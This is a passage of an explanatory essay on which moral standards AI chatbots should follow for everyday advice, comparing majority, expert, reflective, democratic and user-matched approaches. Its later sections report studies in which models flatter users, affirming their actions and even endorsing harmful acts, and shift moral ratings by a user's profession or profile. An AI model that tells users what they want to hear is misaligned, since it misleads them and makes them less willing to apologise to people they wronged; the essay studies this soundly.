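| Which general approach to ethics is right? | Virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 37%; deontology, which starts from duties, 32%; consequentialism, which looks to results, 31% |
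| Should a bystander divert the trolley to save five people? | Yes 63%, no 13% |
| Should a bystander push a man off a bridge to save five people? | No 56%, yes 22% |
| Is it permissible to eat animals or animal products? | Both 48%, animal products only 27%, neither 18% |
| Are there objective moral facts? | Yes 62%, no 26% |

Eating animals is the closest of these to an everyday question. Philosophers were almost evenly split on it, with 48% accepting eating meat and 45% rejecting it. Among specialists in normative ethics, 49% rejected it. A developer who followed the expert majority might therefore get a different answer by polling ethicists instead of all philosophers. The sample also leaves out clergy and others whom some people consider moral experts, and philosophers outside the main English-speaking countries were eligible only if they had published in English.

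Bourget and Chalmers don't offer the results as a guide to the truth. They say philosophers' views might be a guide if philosophy tends to converge on the truth, but that it isn't clear it does. A defender of experts could still point to the trolley question, on which a clear majority of philosophers agrees. But the expert standard has the same problem as the majority standard, because experts give clear guidance on some cases and divide on others. Where they divide, a developer has to decide whether to follow most of them or represent them all.

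### Why popular advice isn't expert advice

Another way to look for experts is to ask people which advice they think is best. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's (Scientific American, *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*), with no significant difference in nuance (The Decoder). Dillion and colleagues concluded that in some respects models had reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning.

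*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) reports a similar comparison that avoids two weaknesses of this one. Some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data, whereas the 20 dilemmas they gave GPT-4 had all appeared after that model's release. Some of the raters they recruited also had relevant experience. These were business students and a panel of 18 experts (four pastors, a rabbi and 13 academics), 17 of whom took part. To keep style from deciding the outcome, they gave the model one of Appiah's replies to imitate.

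When raters had to choose without knowing who had written what, they chose the model's advice 57% of the time. People recruited online chose it 60% of the time, the expert panel 56% and the business students 51%. Only the online group's result differed reliably from an even split, and only 11 experts made this comparison. The study gives reasonable evidence that GPT-4's advice seemed about as useful as Appiah's, and today's models are much more capable than GPT-4.

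The ratings are weaker evidence that the advice was right. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that a quick reader might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time. He thought it wrongheaded to assume that the average casual rater is more reliable than Appiah.

People can often recognize good work they couldn't have produced. A reader may follow a proof that only a mathematician could have found, because the reader can check each step. But a person rating moral advice has to check it against moral views they already hold, so they will tend to rate advice highly when they agree with it. Letting raters pick the expert is therefore close to letting them make the moral judgments themselves, and a developer who relies on their ratings has returned to following the majority.

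Raters also reward good writing. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral explanations above those of university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the difference to style. In Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (2026), Terwiesch says that Appiah similarly attributed the newspaper result to the model's persuasiveness and its having found a "cultural average". If that's right, the model did well by sounding convincing and saying what most readers already believed, neither of which requires moral expertise.

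### Reaching a considered view step by step

The reflective standard avoids the search for an expert by asking where a person's own views would lead. The best-known account of how to find out is reflective equilibrium, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, describes it as mutual adjustment among considered judgments, general principles and background theories, instead of deduction from one basic rule. Here is how it might go for the husband who read his wife's messages:

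1. He lists the judgments he is confident about when he is calm. It was fine for him to read her messages, because he was worried about the marriage. It would be wrong for her to read his messages to his brother about a health scare. It's fine for parents to check a ten-year-old's phone.
2. He looks for a principle that would explain these judgments. He tries "People may read a family member's private messages if they are seriously worried."
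3. He tests it. The principle fits his own case and the child's, but it would also allow his wife to read the messages to his brother, since she might be seriously worried about his health.
4. He has to give something up. He could accept that she may read his messages, or find a relevant difference between the two cases. If he can't find one, he could drop the principle and admit that he was wrong to read hers. He decides that worry justifies reading a child's messages because a child can't yet look after itself, and that he should have asked his wife what was going on.
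5. He brings in what else he believes about the world. Perhaps he learns that secret checking usually feeds jealousy instead of settling it, or he thinks about what privacy in a marriage is for. Either might make him revise the principle again.
6. He stops when his judgments, principles and other beliefs support one another. New cases or facts may start him off again.

Norman Daniels, who developed the method in a 1979 paper, called the version that includes the fifth step "wide" reflective equilibrium. That step requires the husband to consider rival principles and the arguments for them, including some he would never have thought of himself. Otherwise, he might only make his prejudices consistent with one another.

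Any judgment can be revised, including the one the husband came to ask about. This is the main difference from a survey, which would have recorded him as someone who thinks it's fine to read a partner's messages.

### Ideal observers and extrapolated wishes

Other philosophers have described an ideal judge instead of a process. Adam Smith imagined an impartial spectator, and in 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth defined the idea more exactly. Firth's ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly imagine everything that everyone involved experiences. The observer has no personal stake in the case, feels no emotion towards particular people, judges consistently and is otherwise a normal human being. On this view, calling an act wrong means that such an observer would disapprove of it.

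The ideal observer would know what was in the messages, what the husband suspected and how his wife felt when she found out. A chatbot has only the husband's account, so even a model that reasoned perfectly would often reach a different verdict from the observer's. The model could at least ask him what his wife would say.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, took the idea further in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed a goal for a future superintelligent machine, not a method for answering everyday moral questions. The machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

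Yudkowsky recognized that the extrapolation might go badly and named three ways to measure this. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is, "muddle" is how much a person's extrapolated wishes contradict one another, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The husband's extrapolated view has low distance if he would quickly recognize it as what he should have thought all along. He would have less reason to accept a conclusion he could understand only after centuries of further thought.

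Yudkowsky also wanted stopping the machine to require less agreement than making it act. This caution is sensible for something that might reshape the world, but it gives a chatbot little help with the cases that divide people. The proposal calls for inaction where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, but a user who has asked a question still needs a reply.

### Why reflection may not settle the matter

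People who start from different views may still disagree after reflection. Suppose another man believes, just as firmly, that spouses should have no secrets. He notices that this allows his wife to read his messages to his brother, and he accepts it. His views are as consistent as the first husband's, and learning more about jealousy may not change them, because he never thought that checking cured suspicion. Unlike the first husband, he concludes that he did nothing wrong.

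People who use similar procedures can still reach different conclusions. Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their class, race, sex or talents. He argued that they would protect basic liberties and accept inequalities only if these benefited the worst off. Neuman points out that the economist John Harsanyi used a similar procedure but concluded that people would choose the greatest total welfare, even if a few did badly, if they had an equal chance of being anyone and maximized what they could expect on average. Rawls and Harsanyi disagree because they make different assumptions about risk, which the procedure doesn't specify.

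The survey of philosophers is also discouraging, since people who reflect on ethics for a living still divide almost equally among three general approaches. But no philosopher has all the facts or unlimited time, so their views may still be far from those they would reach with both. Reflection would probably narrow disagreements that depend on facts, such as whether smacking teaches children to behave, more than disagreements about how much spouses owe each other. Where people still disagree after reflection, the developer still has to choose whose reflective judgment to follow.

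The other main objection is that someone has to predict what people would conclude after reflection, and nobody can check the prediction because nobody has finished reflecting. A developer who thinks it's harmless to skip a cousin's wedding might sincerely predict that everyone would agree on reflection, and could dismiss any survey to the contrary as unreflective. The standard is meant to respect people's own judgment, but it could let the developer overrule that judgment while claiming to follow it.

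A model might make the prediction instead. Neuman suggests that language models could support a computational form of wide reflective equilibrium, because they can compare principles, produce counterexamples and spot inconsistent judgments. He also warns that they may write polished reconciliations where people really disagree. Readers can't tell from the fluency of a model's account of what everyone would eventually accept whether it's true.

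Researchers could test a more modest version by asking a sample of people for verdicts, giving them the relevant facts and the best arguments on each side, letting them discuss the cases for a day and then asking again. A developer could have a model follow the later verdicts and check its predictions against the later verdicts of new groups. This would measure somewhat better-informed opinion, which is much less than Firth or Yudkowsky had in mind. Participants would also need more than the brief pause Schwitzgebel and Cushman imposed, since it didn't make anyone's verdicts steadier.

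### What voting is supposed to add

If neither experts nor reflection can show which moral standards are correct, perhaps a developer should let the public decide. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine whether this follows in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. They compare "epistocratic" approaches, which take an AI's standards from moral theories or experts, with "democratic" ones, which let the people affected decide.

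Steingrüber and Baum argue that disagreement among reasonable people should make everyone less certain about which considerations matter and how much. It should also make people uncertain whether there is a correct answer, whether it's the same for everyone and whether anyone can know it. The problem extends beyond ethics, because an AI also has to weigh law and manners. Their example is whether people may stand in the middle of an escalator and block those who want to walk.

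If a developer could prove that a standard was correct, the proof would justify building it into a model, even if some users objected. Without a proof, the developer faces a "justificatory gap". Democratic approaches try to fill this gap with a political justification, that everyone affected had a say, as in an election.

One reason to involve the public is that it may produce better results. People may know what is good for them better than experts do, and experts may have biases that harm groups they don't belong to. Steingrüber and Baum reply that people sometimes vote against their own interests. They also note that supporters of experts can use Condorcet's theorem about large electorates too, by letting only experts vote. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, which fits badly with the uncertainty that motivated the democratic approach.

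The other kind of reason is that imposing experts' standards on people is wrong in itself, whatever the results. Steingrüber and Baum separate two versions of this objection. In one, experts would gain illegitimate authority over users, where authority means the ability to give people new reasons to act, as a teacher does by setting homework. In the other, experts would coerce users by restricting what they can do, as the police can. Steingrüber and Baum think the coercion argument is stronger because AI systems rarely issue commands but quite often prevent people from doing things. For example, an assistant that refuses to buy meat stops the user from getting it without ordering anyone to become a vegetarian.

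To show that coercion justifies a democratic approach over an expert one, its supporters would have to establish four claims:

- **A model's standards can coerce its users.** The coercer would be the company that set the standards, not the model. Even so, a user who can easily switch to another assistant, or walk to a butcher, isn't coerced any more than a customer is by a vegan supermarket. Coercion becomes possible when everyone has to use the same system.
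- **The coercion would be unjustified.** Supporters have to explain how they can be sure that coercion is wrong while being so unsure about morality in general. They might answer that people are more certain of some moral claims than others. They also have to show that nothing else could justify the coercion.
- **A democratic procedure would justify it.** Every procedure rests on moral assumptions, such as that each person's vote should count equally, and some people may reject them. The public may also agree on too little to settle the cases that divide people, as in Anthropic's experiment with public principles.
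- **Experts couldn't avoid or justify it.** They might avoid it by making sure that several models with different standards are available. They might justify it with a rule for acting under moral uncertainty.

The best-known rule of that kind is to "maximize expected choiceworthiness". The decision-maker scores each option according to each moral view, multiplies each score by the probability that the view is correct, and adds up the results:

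$$EC(a) = \sum_i p_i \times CW_i(a)$$

Suppose an adviser is 60% confident that people have no duty to lend money to friends and 40% confident that refusing a friend in need is a serious wrong. On the first view, refusing scores 0 and lending scores −1, because it costs the lender something. On the second, refusing scores −10 and lending scores 0. The expected score is −4 for refusing and −0.6 for lending, so the rule favors lending, even though the adviser thinks the first view is more likely correct.

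The rule accounts for disagreement without taking a vote, but somebody has to choose the probabilities and decide that a serious wrong on one view is ten times as bad as a small drawback on another. If the second view scored refusing at −1 instead of −10, the rule would favor refusing. The result is therefore only as well justified as those numbers, and a user who disputes them has little reason to accept it.

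### Whether advice coerces anyone

A chatbot that tells the husband he was wrong doesn't stop him from reading his wife's messages again. He can ignore the advice, so by Steingrüber and Baum's definition the advice doesn't coerce him. The argument they consider strongest therefore gives a developer little reason to follow the public instead of experts on everyday moral questions.

This argument has more force when someone other than the user acts on the model's verdict. If a dating app suspends members whose conduct a model condemns, those members can't simply ignore the model's judgment. Having many models to choose from also helps users less if the models all give similar judgments, and the three models that Machidon and colleagues tested gave moral reasons more like one another's than like people's.

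When a chatbot advises a husband, "You owe your wife an apology," it tells him, correctly or not, about a claim on him. It doesn't exercise authority, because if he owes her an apology, he owed it before he asked. A teacher exercises authority by setting homework, which gives students a reason to act that they didn't have before. A model could have authority of this kind if a couple agreed to let it settle their quarrels, though that authority would come from their agreement.

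Neither argument covers the worry that a model can change how millions of people think about marriage or friendship without preventing anyone from doing anything. In Meincke and colleagues' main experiment, 73% of choices favored a human adviser when people had not yet seen any advice. After they had read both answers and knew which was which, only 53% favored the human's. People who start out wary of a model's moral advice may come to accept it readily. That influence is probably a better reason than coercion for giving the public some say in what a chatbot tells people, and for telling users whose judgments it follows.

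### Combining experts and the public

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that relying on experts or public procedures alone may not be enough, because experts can't prove their standards correct, and public procedures rest on contestable assumptions and may yield too little agreement to guide a model. They suggest that a mixture may work best, at least for some uses, along with safeguards to keep a single company or a set of very similar models from dominating the market.

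Experts and the public could divide the work of moral judgment in several ways. Experts could handle some types of case and the public others. Or the two groups could split the steps of a single judgment: identifying the relevant considerations, deciding how much each one matters, and combining them into a verdict. For example, the public could list the considerations, and experts could add any it missed or veto any it should not have included.

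For everyday judgments, having experts and the public handle different steps of each judgment looks more promising than assigning them different cases. The evidence gives little reason to trust philosophers' verdicts over other people's, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier research in which philosophy graduate students were much better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. Experts could therefore point out that a common view about phone privacy in marriage treats husbands and wives differently, or that it depends on a mistaken belief about jealousy. The public could then decide how to weigh privacy against honesty in a marriage, and change their verdicts if the experts' points convince them.

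Steingrüber and Baum leave open who should do what, and under which conditions. The veto would need particular care, because experts who could remove any consideration they thought irrelevant could decide many cases before the public weighed anything. Requiring experts to publish their reasons and letting the public restore what they removed would reduce that power while keeping their help.

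## Matching the individual user

A model that follows polls or expert panels may judge users by standards they don't share. Suppose a woman believes that adult children should give their parents part of their wages. Last year she stopped so that she could save for an apartment, and she asks a chatbot whether that was wrong. A model that follows the American majority would probably tell her that the money is hers. A model that matches the user would start from her own belief, and it might tell her that she has let her parents down.

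### The case for starting from the asker's values

An answer that rests on premises the user rejects won't help her decide what to do, even if most Americans accept them. People already choose advisers who share their premises. A Catholic with a question about marriage, for example, may take it to a priest, expecting an answer based on Catholic teaching.

User matching also helps people who are poorly served by any shared default. Members of a small religious community may be outvoted on almost every question under the majority standard, and under the distributional standard they get an answer they can accept only by chance. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, trace part of the problem to training methods that reflect people's preferences only on average. In the invented population of three groups, matching the answer to the asker's group did best, with 71% of askers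 agreeing with the answer they got.

The third argument is that no group imposes its values on the others. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, point out that people may legitimately disagree about the values that should guide a model. If each user's values govern only that user's answers, the developer doesn't have to choose between them. This is only partly true, because the developer still decides how to find out what users value, which values the model will refuse to follow, and what it tells people who have revealed nothing about themselves.

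### From a questionnaire to an answer

The most direct way to learn what people value is to ask them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used a standard questionnaire that describes 57 people and asks how similar each one is to the respondent. It measures 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and caring for others. Their method has four steps:

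1. Average the user's ratings for each value, then subtract the user's overall average. A positive number means that the value matters more to this person than most values do.
2. Have a language model rate how relevant each value is to the question: 0, 0.5 or 1.
3. Multiply the two numbers and select the two values with the highest results. Also note up to two relevant values that the user ranks below average.
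4. Get the model to stress the selected values and play down the others.

With invented numbers, the woman who stopped paying her parents might look like this:

| Value | Importance to her | Relevance to the question | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Caring for people close to her | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Freedom to choose her own actions | −0.6 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Protecting nature | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

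The model would stress tradition and caring and give less weight to her freedom. It would ignore her concern for nature, which has nothing to do with her parents.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried several ways to carry out the last step. The simplest is to name the values in the prompt. Another, activation steering, pushes the model's text towards a value by adding numbers to its internal calculations. The third gives the model a small set of extra weights for each value, trained on pairs of answers, only one of which expresses the value.

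They tested these on 152 profiles of real Americans, chosen to be as varied as possible, and on invented dilemmas in which two values conflict. A second model rated how strongly each answer expressed each relevant value. The table shows how closely the order of values in the answers matched the order in the user's profile, and how a third model rated the reasoning. For the match, 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

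| What the model received | Match with the user's values | Quality of reasoning (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Selected values in the prompt, plus steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Selected values in the prompt, plus trained weights | 0.52 | 3.41 |

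Demographic information barely helped. Knowing the person's values helped, and selecting the values relevant to the question helped more. These results come from a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, but the four methods that need no access to a model's internals ranked in the same order on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Human readers noticed less of a difference. On a six-point scale, 51 people rated the presence of the selected values at 4.44 in ordinary answers and 4.62 in answers that used the prompt alone. Users might not notice such a small change. The raters also weren't judging advice about their own lives, so their ratings don't show whether users would feel better served.

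Steering produced the best match for people who put concern for others first, and the worst for those who put power, status, achievement or wealth first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect this is because models lean towards cautious, prosocial advice by default. If two people asked whether it was wrong to miss a cousin's wedding for a job interview, the answer would therefore fit the one who ranks achievement highest less well than the one who ranks family highest. Developers should decide openly whether some values deserve less weight, even if they might be glad that a model is hard to steer towards advice favoring power. Ambition isn't a vice, and the people affected wouldn't otherwise know that the service works less well for them.

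Adams and colleagues instead match users by choosing among finished answers. In one of their test questions, the choice is between breaking up with a partner amicably and burning all your bridges. A model scores each answer on six moral concerns, including care, loyalty and authority, after seeing examples that people have scored. A program then picks the answer whose scores are closest to the user's profile. This makes the choice easy to inspect, but the program can't pick anything better than the best answer available.

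### Matching that nobody asked for

A model can also adapt its judgments to a user who has never filled in a questionnaire or mentioned a moral view. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, tested this with 20 professions, from judge and physician to payday lender and repossession agent. In each conversation, a simulated user named a profession and discussed ordinary problems from that work over four messages. The messages contained no moral views, and the researchers matched them for length and structure. The user then asked the model to rate how wrong a single act was, from 0 to 100.

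The ten acts included killing, deceiving, breaking a promise and breaking the law. Fourie and colleagues ran every combination of profession and act 30 times on each of two models, for 12,000 conversations.

GPT-4.1-mini's average rating of breaking the law differed by 36.2 points between the user professions that got the most lenient and the harshest ratings. Its ratings of depriving someone of pleasure varied slightly more, by 36.8 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the difference for breaking the law was 21.7 points. Users who enforced rules for a living, such as debt collectors, tended to get harsher ratings, and community organizers got milder ones. The casino pit boss got GPT-4.1-mini's highest rating for cheating.

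Ratings also vary when the profession stays the same, so Fourie and colleagues calculated how much of the variation lay between professions:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{between}}}{SS_{\text{between}} + SS_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $SS_{\text{between}}$ is the sum of the squared distances from each profession's average to the overall average, counted once per rating, and $SS_{\text{within}}$ is the sum of the squared distances from each rating to its own profession's average. Suppose the ratings were 80 and 90 in two conversations with a judge, and 50 and 60 in two with a community organizer. The professions' averages are 85 and 55, and the overall average is 70. $SS_{\text{between}}$ is then 4 × 15², or 900, and $SS_{\text{within}}$ is 4 × 5², or 100, so η² is 0.9, which means profession would account for 90% of the variation.

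| Act | η², GPT-4.1-mini | η², Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Breaking the law | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Depriving someone of pleasure | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Cheating | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Breaking a promise | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Killing | 0.37 | 0.11 |

By convention, an η² of 0.14 or more counts as large. But η² measures the share of variation that a factor explains, so it can be large even when the ratings barely vary. Gemini's ratings of killing averaged 99.5 and hardly moved, so the profession made no practical difference there. The high values for deceiving and promise-breaking matter more, because everyday moral judgments are often about these.

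The study tested two small models, which answered without reasoning first. GPT-4.1-mini sometimes rated breaking the law as worse than killing, which suggests that its individual ratings are unreliable. The study also had no neutral condition. When the researchers tried a generic opening, the models still attributed a profession to the user, so the results show that judgments differ between professions but not which professions change a model's usual judgment. A conversation about repossessing cars might also make any later answer stricter, whoever the user is.

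No one asked real debt collectors what they think of breaking the law either, so the models were at most matching an idea of what debt collectors are like.

Chatbots that remember past conversations have much more information about the user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, then tested models' personal advice with and without context from those conversations. A short profile of the user, like those that memory features store, made models more likely to find no fault with the user. The increase was 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Some models also became more agreeable after an artificial conversation unrelated to the user, so that increase can't come from matching the user.

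### Whether matching is flattery under another name

Those results raise the most common objection to user matching, that it will turn into sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. Models are already prone to this. In the full study, which *Science* published in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with people on requests for advice and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. They also gave the models statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. When the models took a clear position, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

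Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how such answers affect people. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a quarrel and read a reply that either backed or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with a model that either backed or criticized them.

After the real discussions, people whose model had backed them rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologize or make changes. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read a supportive reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one. Whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral made no difference to these results, and neither did telling people that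 a human had written it.

People nevertheless rated the supportive replies as better and were 13% more likely to say they would return. Myra Cheng, the lead author, worries that people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations (Stanford University, 2026). The experiments don't show how much of the gap comes from support making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry, because they included no neutral reply. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

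These models, though, approved of what users had done regardless of what those users believed, so they weren't matching anyone's values. A flattering model would approve of the woman's decision to stop paying her parents, but a model that matched her values might not. User matching can be stricter than the default, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh say explicitly that they aren't trying to maximize agreement with what users decide.

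This reply is sound in principle, but a model that receives a profile may use it to please the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on messages from invented users, and many of the messages contained claims that called for correction. They counted only inappropriate agreement, so that models weren't penalized for agreeing with something true. Putting the user's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation with a different invented user also raised it, while long analytical text lowered it slightly. So some of the increase comes from personal talk in general, and a developer can't assume that a model given someone's values will use them only to guide its moral judgments.

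The best evidence that the two can come apart is in Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*. They gave models the forum's stories twice, once as the poster told them and once in the third person, and compared how much blame the poster received:

$$\text{Syc} = P(\text{less blame in the first person}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{same blame in both})$$

A score of 0.5 means the model doesn't favor the asker on balance. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and an older open model, Llama 4 Scout, scored 0.56. When the researchers told Claude to engage more warmly with the user's perspective, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. When they had it reach a verdict first and then reword the answer, the reply became much warmer but the score rose only to 0.48.

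To adapt this to user matching, a developer could give the model the user's values and a third-person account that doesn't reveal which party is asking, and have it reach a verdict before writing to the user. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a model could often guess who was asking from whose feelings the account describes. Still, it would let the user's values affect the verdict while reducing the influence of the user's wish to be right.

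### Guessing values from a person's group

Most people won't fill in a questionnaire, so a developer will be tempted to infer their values from age, gender, religion or job. This risks treating people as typical members of groups they may not resemble. A debt collector may be relaxed about breaking the law, but may also be a father, a Methodist and a food bank volunteer. Fourie and colleagues ask which of a user's roles should count when they conflict, but don't claim to have an answer.

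Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) tested such labels in *Synthetic Socratic Debates* by assigning 500 invented identities to four models, which then judged 131 of the forum's most divided dilemmas. Personality and political outlook had the largest effect on how much blame the models assigned. Three of the models blamed the person telling the story more when given a Chinese identity and less when given a French one, while social class made no reliable difference. The researchers note that several of these patterns resemble findings about real people, but warn that the identities may carry stereotypes from the models' training. They didn't ask any Chinese or French people about these dilemmas.

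Gender can affect a verdict even when nobody tells the model to consider it. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) took 11,270 of the forum's conflicts and rewrote each one with every combination of a man and a woman in the two roles. It reports that models are biased in women's favor when they assign blame. The original posts had all drawn at least 70% agreement on a verdict, so these weren't close calls.

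Defenders of user matching can reply that these are arguments for asking people instead of guessing. The evidence supports them, because demographic information barely brought answers closer to what people value. A developer who guesses from a person's group therefore risks stereotyping for little benefit.

Asking users about their values also carries risks. Values are sensitive information, and advice that fits them is likely to be more persuasive, so a company could use a profile of someone's values to sell them things. Poole and Jahanbakhsh think users must give informed consent and be able to withdraw it. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) adds that personalization may mainly benefit people who are comfortable with technology and leave others with a default that fits them badly.

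### The other person in the quarrel

The woman's parents also have an interest in what she is told, but they aren't in the conversation. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, measured how often a model tells both sides of the same quarrel that they weren't in the wrong. They gave each of four models 1,000 pairs of stories, one from each side. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother tells the other version. The models could answer only that the narrator was in the wrong or wasn't. The researchers ran the test through both the API and the ordinary chatbot.

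| Model | Cleared both sides, programmers' interface | Cleared both sides, ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four models sided with both parties much more often in the public chatbot than in the programmers' interface. Klem and Peters can't tell why, but companies add instructions to their chatbots that the interface lacks. The difference matters to auditors because nearly all studies of sycophancy use the programmers' interface. The figures probably overstate sycophancy somewhat, because a model could only give the verdict that nobody was at fault by clearing both parties.

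This result may be compatible with the finding by Isley and colleagues that current models barely favor the asker, because the two studies used different models and different tests. Isley and colleagues changed only the grammatical person, whereas Klem and Peters changed who tells the story, and with it which details seem important. A model might not favor the user and still accept whichever account it receives. Telling a model to take a side also has a strong effect. On a scale from 1 (blame the narrator) to 5 (blame the other party), GPT-4o averaged 3.30 when Liu, Song and colleagues told it to imagine being the narrator, and 1.82 when they told it to imagine being the narrator's opponent.

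If a husband thinks spouses should have no secrets and his wife thinks privacy matters in a marriage, and each consults a chatbot matched to their own values, each may be told that the other was wrong. One could answer that an adviser's job is to help the person who asks, and that the other spouse can consult a model too. That works for a lawyer because a judge will eventually hear both sides, but the couple has no judge to do so.

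The deeper problem with matching a husband's values is that what he owes his wife doesn't depend on them. If he believes that spouses should share everything, he can let her read his messages, but he can't agree on her behalf that he may read hers. His values are a good guide to what he may give up, demand of himself or forgive, but a much weaker guide to what he may do to someone who doesn't share them.

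### What people value and what they like to hear

Even a developer who wants to match only users' values has to learn those values somehow, and the easiest way is to look at which answers users like. Participants in Cheng's experiments preferred replies that made them less willing to apologize, though few of them would list being told they're right among their values.

How strongly people prefer agreement depends on how they are asked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human choices between answers, and in all three the preferred answer was most often just as agreeable as the one it beat. The differences were sharper for moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' grading model rated invalid. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, the preferred answer was more agreeable 23 percentage points more often than it was less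 agreeable. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to express diverse values, the figure was −2 points. The collections also differ in their questions and answers, so the setting may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap fits the idea that people choose differently when thinking about their values than when they have just asked whether they were right.

Some of what people like in a reply is harmless. Isley and colleagues showed 200 people replies that told a forum user they were in the wrong, each next to a warmer version with the same verdict. For human-written replies, participants rated the warmer versions 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. The preference was just as clear among participants who agreed with the verdict. The participants weren't the ones being criticized, so the preference might be weaker among people asking about their own conduct.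 Still, the result suggests a model can give users a good part of what they enjoy without changing the verdict.

A questionnaire that people answer with no quarrel in mind is a better source than their reactions to a verdict. People may describe themselves as more honest or generous than they are, but that may be an advantage here. For example, a man who often lies to his friends but ranks honesty near the top has told the model which standard to hold him to.

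### Where matching could stop

Few people would want a model to match its user without limits, since some users value cruelty or obedience to a violent husband. Kirk and colleagues propose limits at three levels. National or international rules would set the outer bounds, companies and other organizations could set narrower ones, and users could adjust the model within those limits. For everyday moral judgments, the first two levels would set a minimum standard that users could not lower. Fourie and colleagues got steady ratings of killing from Gemini, which looks like such a minimum, but nobody should rely on one that appeared by accident, especially as GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of the same act varied more.

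Fourie and colleagues think researchers should work out how much a model's judgments may differ between people in different roles. Setting a maximum difference in points wouldn't be enough, because some differences are justified. A doctor who tells a friend's wife about the friend's diagnosis has broken a duty that a neighbor doesn't have, so a model that ignored the profession would be making a mistake. It's much harder to justify a stricter view of lying in general for people who work in a casino.

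Given the argument about the other party, how closely the model matches a user's values might depend on who bears the consequences. The model could match them closely on questions about the user's own life, such as whether to forgive an insult or how much to give to charity. When someone else has a claim, it could use the user's values to explain the verdict and suggest what to do next, but base the verdict on a standard that both parties could accept. The woman and her parents may all believe in the duty to share wages, in which case a verdict based on her values would also fit theirs. The husband and wife disagree about privacy, so the developer needs another standard for them.

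A model should also limit how far it follows a value that the user states. Someone who prizes loyalty might insist that a loyal friend would lie to the police. A model that matches the user well would not treat valuing loyalty as a commitment to lying. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for chatbots with memory, includes questions that exaggerate a value from the user's profile to invite agreement.

Developers can check whether a model is applying a user's values or just siding with the user by keeping the value profile fixed and swapping the user's place in the quarrel. The model is siding with the user if it tells someone who values privacy that it was fine to read a partner's messages, but tells someone with the same profile whose messages were read that the partner was wrong. Users could do a little of this checking themselves if the model said which of their values it had relied on, as in "You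 told me that privacy matters a great deal to you, and by that standard you owe her an apology." They could then dispute the value, the verdict or the reasoning that connects them.

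## Following no group

When a husband and wife disagree about privacy, a verdict based on one spouse's values will look biased to the other. A developer might therefore want verdicts that don't depend on any person's or population's opinion.

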